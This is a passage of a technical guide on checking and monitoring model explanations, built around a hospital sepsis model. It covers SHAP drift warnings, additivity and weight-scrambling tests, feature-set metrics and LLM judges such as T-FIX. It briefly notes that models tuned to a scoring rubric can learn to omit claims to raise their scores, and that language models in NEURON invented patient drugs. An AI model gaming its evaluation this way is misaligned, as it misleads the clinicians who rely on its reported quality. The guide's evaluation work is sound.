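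In the control, an increase in background links made the predictions unreliable in all 30 runs, but the mass channel flagged none of them because the model's reliance on A and B had not changed. The distributional channel flagged most of them.

### Why a warning needs a fallback pattern

An explanation can change before the predictions fail only if the model has another feature it can use. When feature A loses its predictive power, a model that can also use feature B still gives the right answers, but importance moves from A to B. If B later weakens as well, the predictions fail, and the time between the shift in importance and this failure is the advance warning. Without a usable B, the predictions fail as soon as A does.

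Suppose the sepsis model can recognise most cases from either high lactate or a fast heart rate. If earlier treatment starts to keep lactate low, the model still catches these patients by heart rate, and their SHAP points move from lactate to heart rate. This shift gives the hospital a warning before another treatment slows heart rates too. A model that relied on lactate alone would start missing patients straight away.

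Szandala and Raczkowski tested this by deleting pattern A and then measuring the accuracy of each of 30 models. Eighteen stayed above 96%, a threshold set in advance. For these, the median lead was 29 steps when A's nodes disappeared, 20.5 when A thinned out, and 14 when nodes disappeared while other links appeared. For the other 12, the median lead was −3.5 steps. A hospital could run a similar check before deployment, but it would need recorded outcomes and a good guess about which input would fail.

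The study also reports a correlation of 0.79 between the lead and the length of the transition, measured from the start of the change to the start of harm. Some of this correlation arises because both intervals end when harm begins, so both tend to be longer in runs where harm comes late.

When Szandala and Raczkowski adjusted each monitor to give no false alarms on the harmless change, a simpler monitor that compared the number of links per node had a median lead of 8 steps across all harmful regimes, versus 3 for the mass channel. The simpler monitor also detected the covariate shift in every run. The advantage of the mass channel is that its alarm indicates a change in what the model relies on, whereas the simpler monitor's alarm doesn't show whether the model is affected.

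The lead also depends on the explanation method. In a separate test, two methods that gave continuous importance scores had median leads of more than 20 steps, but a counterfactual method lagged by 7. A counterfactual score depends on whether deleting a link flips the prediction, so it tends to change only when the prediction does.

On real Bitcoin transactions, the mass channel gave a median of 27 steps' warning with no false alarms in 15 control runs, but the researchers had introduced the damage themselves. The data also included a natural change, the shutdown of an online black market, and none of the monitors that worked without recorded outcomes warned of it. Gradual damage that arises naturally remains untested.

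### Stable attributions and rising error rates

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (*FMMO*, September 2026) show how attributions can fail as a warning. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets, added noise to the test data, and compared the models' most important features before and after. They measured importance with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models.

One experiment altered the age and race features in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. A false positive here means the model wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend.

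| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points in each group, but false positives rose by 33 points in the protected group and 26 in the privileged one. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the change, and the explanations remained largely stable, so an auditor who looked only at the top features would have missed the rise in false positives.

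On synthetic data, too, one model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while its top five features stayed in the same order. Drift did change attributions in other tests, especially when the noise was strong, but stable attributions are not a reliable sign of safety.

Zafar and colleagues attribute this stability to the way local methods perturb the data around a single case. That describes LIME better than TreeSHAP, which calculates its scores from the structure of the trees. A simpler reason may be that the comparison used average absolute scores, which can keep the same order even when the scores for many individuals change. A detector trained on the full set of explanations might have found more changes, but Zafar and colleagues did not test one.

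Zafar and colleagues propose FMMO, which combines TreeSHAP with a surrogate decision tree, a detector for changes in the inputs, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. It flags the model for an audit if any of these raises an alarm. It did so in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model that they report, but all of them involved drift, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. They acknowledge that tests on data without drift are needed.

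The surrogate tree may be especially prone to false alarms. On a consumer-spending dataset, one model's AUROC stayed at 0.87 after the researchers added noise, but the top five features of the surrogates fitted before and after overlapped by only 25%. The second surrogate had learned from the altered data, so it may have changed more than the model's behaviour did.

FMMO doesn't measure false positives by group while it runs, because that requires recorded outcomes. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had sepsis, even if some diagnoses are disputed. It should therefore track false alerts and missed cases for each site and patient group, alongside its measures of expert agreement.

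## Checks that run without a human

The illustrative hospital's doctors can judge perhaps a hundred explanations a month, but its sepsis model may produce a hundred a day. Software has to check the rest without a person judging each case. *Unifying VXAI*, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, covers only automatic tests of this kind and sorts them into 41 groups. These tests are objective and save time and money, but the review still treats studies with people as the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps its reader.

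Some automatic checks need only a model and the explanation software. Others also need knowledge that experts have written down in advance.

| Check | What it needs | Passes if | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | The model | The average prediction plus the scores equals the prediction | The right total spread over the wrong features |
| Weight randomisation | A copy of the model | Explanations change when the weights are scrambled | Scores that are random or attached to the wrong features |
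| Known reasoning | A simple test model | The scores match the known answer | Errors that arise only in more complex models |
| Permitted features | A list from experts | No forbidden feature is among the top three | Forbidden information that enters through a permitted feature |
| Expected directions | A list from experts | A worse reading never lowers the risk | The right direction with far too little weight |
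| Feature sets | A set for each kind of case | The top features overlap enough with the set | A model that uses other features than the explanation shows |
| Written criteria | Criteria and a judge model | The average claim scores above a set level | Text that matches the criteria but not the model |

### Scores that add up

SHAP scores should account for the whole gap between the average prediction $\phi_0$ and the prediction $f(x)$. Software can check this for every patient:

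$$\Bigl| f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i \Bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, such as 0.1 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. It follows from the definition of SHAP, so exact scores that fail the check point to a software fault. The software may have dropped a feature, used the wrong average, or put scores in log-odds next to a prediction in percentage points. The check doesn't suit methods that never promised a fixed total, such as plain gradients.

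A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct. For the patient at the smaller site, the site version of the illustrative model adds 24 points for the site code, 8 for lactate and 4 for heart rate. The stale explanation from the clinical version gives 0, 25 and 11. Both add up to 36, so the stale explanation passes. Some estimation methods, including the widely used KernelSHAP, force the total to be correct, so their scores pass even when the software has sampled too few feature combinations to estimate them well.

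Two sets of scores can both pass the additivity check and still measure different things. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways for software to treat a feature whose value is unknown. It can fill in values from other patients, or it can infer likely values from the known features. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model uses only the site code, and high lactate occurs in every patient at the smaller site and in nobody else. The first approach gives the code 24 points and lactate 0. Under the second, high lactate implies the smaller site, so each feature gets 12. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report such choices alongside the scores. The hospital should log them too, because a change of approach between versions would pass the additivity check and look like a change in the model.

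### Scrambling the weights

An explanation that depends on the model should change when the model's weights are scrambled. To check this, software copies the model, shuffles the copy's weights or replaces them with random numbers, explains the same cases again, and compares the two sets of explanations. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes how this test became well known by showing that some methods for highlighting parts of images, such as guided backpropagation, gave maps that did not depend on the model's weights. Those methods had done well on other measures.

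The test would expose the faulty explainer that shows "lactate 25, heart rate 11" for everyone, even though that explainer had perfect stability scores. It would also expose software that still reads the file for version 1, because scrambling version 2 would change nothing on the screen.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains why a network places two images near each other or far apart. The researchers shuffled the network's layers cumulatively, once from the top down and once from the bottom up. Rank correlations between the original and new maps stayed between −0.24 and 0.30, which is a good result. They also shuffled each layer on its own. Most of those correlations were low too, but the fourth layer's was 0.92.

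A correlation of 0.92 can mean that the explanation does not depend on that layer. It can also mean that shuffling the layer hardly affected the network's output, in which case a faithful explanation should stay the same. The hospital should therefore also measure how much the predictions change, and count only the runs in which they change a lot.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialised ten randomly chosen layers and scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation. The fourth layer above would score 0.08 on that scale. The absolute value is sensible because a map with every score reversed still has the same structure, so it should not count as a completely new explanation.

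Software that printed random numbers would pass this test, since its explanations always change. Software that swapped the columns for lactate and the site code would also pass. The test also needs access to the model's weights, which a supplier's interface does not provide, and a model made of decision trees has no layers to shuffle. For trees, the hospital can use the review's second test, which trains another model on the same records with the outcomes shuffled and checks that its explanations differ from the original model's.

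### A test model with a known answer

Swapped columns are easy to find when the correct explanation is known. DFKI's catalogue describes tests on models whose reasoning people can read directly, such as linear models, decision trees, and small neural networks with hand-set weights. The tester runs the explanation software on such a model and measures the error in the software's scores. If the model uses only a few features, the tester can instead calculate the explanation's precision and recall in finding them.

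The hospital could write a linear test model that adds 28 points for the smaller site and 8 for each unit of lactate, and ignores everything else. One patient in seven comes from the smaller site, and average lactate is 1.5. A patient from that site with a lactate of 2.5 should get 24 points for the site code, 8 for lactate and 0 for every other feature. If the software reports 8 for the site code and 24 for lactate, the columns are swapped, even though the total is still 32.

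Passing shows that the software works on this test model. The deployed model may combine features differently, so the hospital still needs to run removal tests on it. The test model should also include an interaction, such as extra points when lactate and heart rate are both high, because testing on a linear model alone cannot reveal errors in how the software splits shared credit. Written explanations are harder to test this way. DFKI notes that a person can easily compare a text with known reasoning, but automating the comparison remains difficult.

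### Rules from the sepsis committee

The simplest stored knowledge is a list of forbidden features, such as the site code. Software can compare this list with the top three features in every explanation. This check can't detect a model that identifies the smaller site by how that site's laboratory rounds lactate readings.

Given a list of which way inputs should move the predicted risk, software can test the model and the explanation separately. To test the model, it raises the lactate in a copy of a patient's record and checks that the predicted risk does not fall. To test the explanation, it checks that a lactate reading higher than any in the reference data does not get negative points. If only the second test fails, the fault is probably in the explanation. Neither test checks the size of the effect, so a model that gave lactate 1 point and the site code 35 would pass both.

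### Feature sets for network attacks

Experts don't have to write every list themselves, because some can be derived from public catalogues. In *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025) did this for software that detects network attacks. For each type of attack, they looked up the attackers' techniques in ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, and the matching detection methods in D3FEND, its counterpart for defenders. From these they derived the network measurements that an analyst would expect to matter.

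Their three metrics, FAP, FAR and FAF1, are the precision, recall and F1 of the explanation's top $k$ features, measured against the expected set.

The set for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, has ten features. If two of an explanation's top five are in that set, FAP is 2/5 = 0.40, FAR is 2/10 = 0.20 and FAF1 is 4/15 ≈ 0.27. Even if all five were in the set, FAR would be only 0.50, so scores are comparable only at the same $k$.

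Alquliti and colleagues trained three detectors on CICIDS2017, a standard set of recorded network traffic, and explained their correct detections with SHAP. They averaged the scores within each type of attack and then across types.

| Top features used | Random forest (FAP / FAR) | Deep network (FAP / FAR) | Convolutional and recurrent network (FAP / FAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
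| 10 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.11 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.82 |

The deep network's explanations put expected features near the top more often than the others did, which matters to an analyst who reads only a few lines of each alert. The scores in the bottom row look better than they are, because 40 features picked at random from the dataset's roughly 80 would include about half of any set. Five random features would have a FAP of about 0.13 against a set of ten, so the forest's 0.09 may be no better than chance.

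Two types of attack, infiltration and botnets, had a FAR of zero at every $k$ because the catalogues had yielded no features for their expected sets. These zeros therefore don't measure the quality of the explanations. Alquliti and colleagues conclude that low scores can mean that the expected sets need work, and suggest using feedback from users to correct them. When a hospital's software has no expected set for a case, it should report "no reference" instead of zero, and show the committee which patients its lists don't cover.

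### Separate scores for fidelity and plausibility

A written explanation can misrepresent the model or be medically wrong, and one combined score would not show which had happened. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, score the two separately. Their system predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It gives a language model the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and a knowledge base with thresholds and directions for 18 clinical inputs. The language model uses these to write an explanation for clinicians.

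The fidelity score is the share of attribution that belongs to the features the text mentions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{top features mentioned}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{top features}} |\phi_j|}$$

The plausibility score compares each claim with clinical thresholds, expected directions and guideline rules. A claim scores 1 if it agrees with them, 0.6 if it partly agrees, 0.5 if it is a neutral mention and 0 if it contradicts them. The final score is the average across claims.

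For the patient at the smaller site, a note that correctly described only lactate and heart rate would have perfect plausibility. Its coverage would be 12/36 ≈ 0.33, because the site code accounts for the other 24 points. If the note mentioned the code and lactate instead, coverage would rise to 0.89 and plausibility would fall. From the two scores together, the hospital would know that the first note needs correcting and that the second describes a defective model.

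NEURON's accounts averaged 0.94 for coverage and 0.68 for plausibility. Coverage gives full credit for mentioning a feature, even if the text gets its direction wrong. The average was 0.72 on a stricter measure that requires the right name, value and direction for each feature. Both measures compare the text with the SHAP scores, so they are reliable only if those scores are. NEURON's SHAP scores passed the additivity check almost exactly, but outdated scores with the right total would also pass.

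Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran each measurement 30 times on the same patient's data, so their intervals show how much the text varies from run to run but give little information about how the scores would vary between patients.

A second language model also judged the accounts. It rated them 0.81 overall, compared with 0.56 for a plain text version of the SHAP scores. Nearly all of the difference came from plausibility, usefulness and how well the text made sense of the case. The faithfulness ratings were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75, so the higher overall rating mostly reflected better prose. Clinicians have not yet rated the accounts, which the paper lists as the next step. The language models also invented facts despite strict instructions. In some runs, a small model wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither.

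### Scoring a sepsis note with T-FIX

*T-FIX* uses written criteria that apply to any explanation of a given task, so experts don't have to mark each case. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, including predicting sepsis within 12 hours from the first two hours of an emergency visit. For each task, a language model drafted criteria from the research literature, and experts removed, added and refined them. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. That may mean the drafts were good, but experts who start from a finished list may also accept items they would not have written.

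The sepsis list has nine criteria, including an age of at least 65, a lactate of at least 2 mmol/L, and at least two signs of systemic inflammation, such as a temperature above 38 °C and a heart rate above 90. A language model (GPT-5-mini in the main experiments) then scores each explanation in these steps.

1. It splits the text into separate claims and merges claims that repeat each other, so that saying something twice earns nothing extra.
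2. It removes claims that the patient's record doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive. The removed claims score 0 and still count in the final average.
3. It groups the surviving claims by criterion. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
5. It gives each claim the highest score among its groups, or 0 if it belongs to none, and averages over all the claims.

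Suppose the illustrative hospital's language model generates this explanation: "High risk. Temperature is 38.6 °C, heart rate is 112 and lactate is 3.1. The patient is elderly, looks distressed and was admitted at the smaller site." The record gives the patient's age as 71 and contains nothing about appearance.

| Claim | Supported by the record? | Match with criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature is 38.6 °C | Yes | Signs of inflammation: complete | 1 |
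| Heart rate is 112 | Yes | Signs of inflammation: complete; ratio of heart rate to blood pressure: partial | 1 |
| Lactate is 3.1 | Yes | High lactate: complete | 1 |
| The patient is elderly | Yes | Age of at least 65: partial, because the note gives no age | 0.5 |
| The patient looks distressed | No | Removed | 0 |
| Admitted at the smaller site | Yes | None | 0 |

The score is 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58. Temperature and heart rate get full marks because the method scores them together. An early version scored each claim alone, but experts pointed out that some criteria require a combination of findings. That version also used a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave unstable results, and nobody could say what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6.

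The average does not penalize omissions, so a note that said only "lactate is 3.1" would score 1. A hospital that uses the method should also count how many of the criteria that apply to a patient appear in the note.

### How well the software's scores hold up

Six annotators checked the pipeline on 35 examples, five from each task, with two annotators per example. The experts had trained these annotators, who were doctoral students in machine learning and had co-written the paper. The annotators gave half marks for borderline results.

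| Stage | Items checked | Accuracy | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 | 94% | 0.72 |
| Removing and grouping claims | 295 | 87% | 0.40 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 | 92% | 0.41 |

These figures are encouraging, but the annotators saw the software's output before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Sepsis had the lowest scoring accuracy of the seven tasks (89%) and the lowest kappa (0.35), both based on five examples.

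The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and agreed with most of the scores. On sepsis, they approved of giving half marks for "advanced age" without a number. They objected when the software separately judged findings that doctors would consider together, and when explanations treated risk factors as diagnostic criteria. They also said real diagnosis is more flexible than scoring systems.

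*T-FIX* found no consistent link between expert agreement and accuracy. On the sepsis task with the simplest prompt, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of the six models (0.56) and the lowest accuracy (59%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest agreement (0.36) and the highest accuracy (65%). The gap in accuracy is within the margin of error, so this isn't evidence that higher agreement lowers accuracy. The study could also have missed a weak link, because with 100 examples per task it had only a 17% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

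### Objections to automatic judges

**Criteria go out of date.** If a new guideline raised the lactate threshold from 2 to 4, the score for the claim "lactate is 3.1" would drop from 1 to 0, and the note's score would drop from 0.58 to 0.42. *T-FIX* keeps its criteria separate from the rest of the software, so the hospital could replace the old criterion and rescore its stored notes. But the software can't detect guideline changes, so a named person has to check for them.

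A criterion can also be doubtful from the start. One of the nine criteria gives full credit to an explanation that cites early antibiotics or blood cultures, because they show that a clinician already suspects infection. A model that only detected the staff's suspicion could therefore score well.

**Judge models change.** The study compared three judges on three of its tasks, though not on sepsis, and reports that the ranking of models stayed largely the same. But the scores varied a lot. On maps of cosmic matter, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.45 with one judge and 0.74 with another. The ranking also changed on images of gallbladder surgery, where GPT-5.2 Pro came first with one judge, second with another and last with the third. As with simulatability tests, the hospital should therefore keep the same judge, or run the old and new judges on the same stored notes.

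**Models can learn the rubric.** Without its last two claims, the sepsis note would score 3.5/4 ≈ 0.88 instead of 0.58. One of those claims was unsupported and should have been left out, but the other may have been the main reason for the alert. Tuning the model to raise its score would teach it to omit both.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. NEURON gave its writing model a knowledge base of clinical thresholds and directions, and its plausibility score appears to use the same kind of information. Giving a model good medical facts is reasonable, but the score then partly measures how well the model copies them. The hospital can keep some criteria out of prompts and training, then compare scores on those criteria with scores on the rest. If scores rise only on the criteria the model has seen, that is poor evidence that its explanations have improved.

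**An explanation can match expert judgement without describing how the model made its prediction.** The judge in *T-FIX* is given the patient's record, the prediction and the explanation. It never reruns the model to test what would change the prediction, so even a better judge would not measure fidelity. Reporting a fidelity test alongside the judge's score, such as the input-edit test described earlier, addresses this.

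### Correcting the judge with a few expert ratings

An automatic judge that is too generous can still be useful if the hospital knows how generous it is. Suppose the judge scores several thousand notes and the average is 0.82. Doctors then rate 100 of them, chosen at random, on the same scale and without seeing the judge's scores. On those 100 notes, the judge's average is 0.07 higher than theirs. Subtracting the excess gives the corrected score:

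$$\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bigl(\bar{J}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{E}_{\text{sample}}\bigr) = 0.82 - 0.07 = 0.75$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average and $\bar{E}$ is the doctors' average. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 100 ratings. If the difference between judge and doctor has a standard deviation of 0.3 across notes, the 95% interval is

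$$0.75 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

or 0.69 to 0.81. The uncorrected 0.82 lies outside it. Four hundred ratings would halve the width.

The correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor at telling good notes from bad ones, but it saves experts' time only if the judge does this well. If the doctors' own scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, their 100 ratings alone would give an interval just as narrow, and the thousands of automatic scores would add nothing. If the differences between the judge's scores and the doctors' had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead, the interval would be as narrow as one from about 400 ratings without the judge.

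The hospital has to measure the excess again for each version, because a new model may write in a style that the judge scores higher. In this example, the judge's scores rise after an update while the corrected scores fall.

| | Judge's average | Excess over doctors | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Version 2 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

With 100 separate ratings for each version, the interval for the change runs from about −0.12 to +0.04, so the hospital can't yet conclude that agreement fell. The judge's 4-point rise is not evidence of improvement.

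The 100 notes must be a random sample. If doctors rated only the notes that the software had flagged, the excess would apply only to flagged notes. To score the smaller site separately, the hospital again needs extra randomly drawn notes from there, weighted so that the site isn't overrepresented in the overall average. The correction estimates the average score the doctors would give but doesn't reduce their disagreement, so the hospital still needs to compare the corrected figure with their agreement ceiling.

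### What to run at each update

The hospital should look for software faults first, so that doctors don't mistake them for faults in the model.

1. Record the versions of the model, explanation software, reference data, criteria and judge, and change only the model. If a guideline has changed since the last update, the sepsis committee has to revise the criteria before scoring begins, and the hospital then scores both versions against the old and new criteria.
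2. Run the explanation software on the test model with known reasoning. A mismatch goes to the engineers.
3. Check additivity for every case on the reference panel. A failure goes to the engineers.
4. Scramble the weights in a copy of the new model. If the predictions change a lot and the explanations hardly change, the engineers have to find out why before anyone reads the explanations.
5. Run a removal test on the new model, with random features as a control. For written notes, change a factor in the record and check whether the note mentions it when the answer changes. If the explanations do little better than the control, the hospital should withhold them, and no expert approval can replace this result.
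6. Apply the lists of forbidden features and expected directions. One forbidden feature in a top three, or one reversed direction in the model, calls in an expert before release, however good the averages are.
7. Score agreement on the reference panel, and score written notes against the criteria, separately for each site. A fall that meets the hospital's definition of a lapse calls in an expert. So does an influential feature that no list or criterion covers, since it could be a defect, like the site code, or a real sign of illness that the committee has missed.
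8. Have doctors rate 100 random explanations from the new version, even if it has passed every other step. If the interval for the corrected score extends below the lowest acceptable level, they rate more. If the judge's excess has clearly changed, they read the cases where they and the judge differ most, and the hospital stops relying on the judge until they have explained the difference.
9. After release, repeat steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 on recent patients, using the rotating expert sample for step 7. Patients for whom the software reports "no reference" go to an expert, who decides what should have mattered and adds it to the lists.
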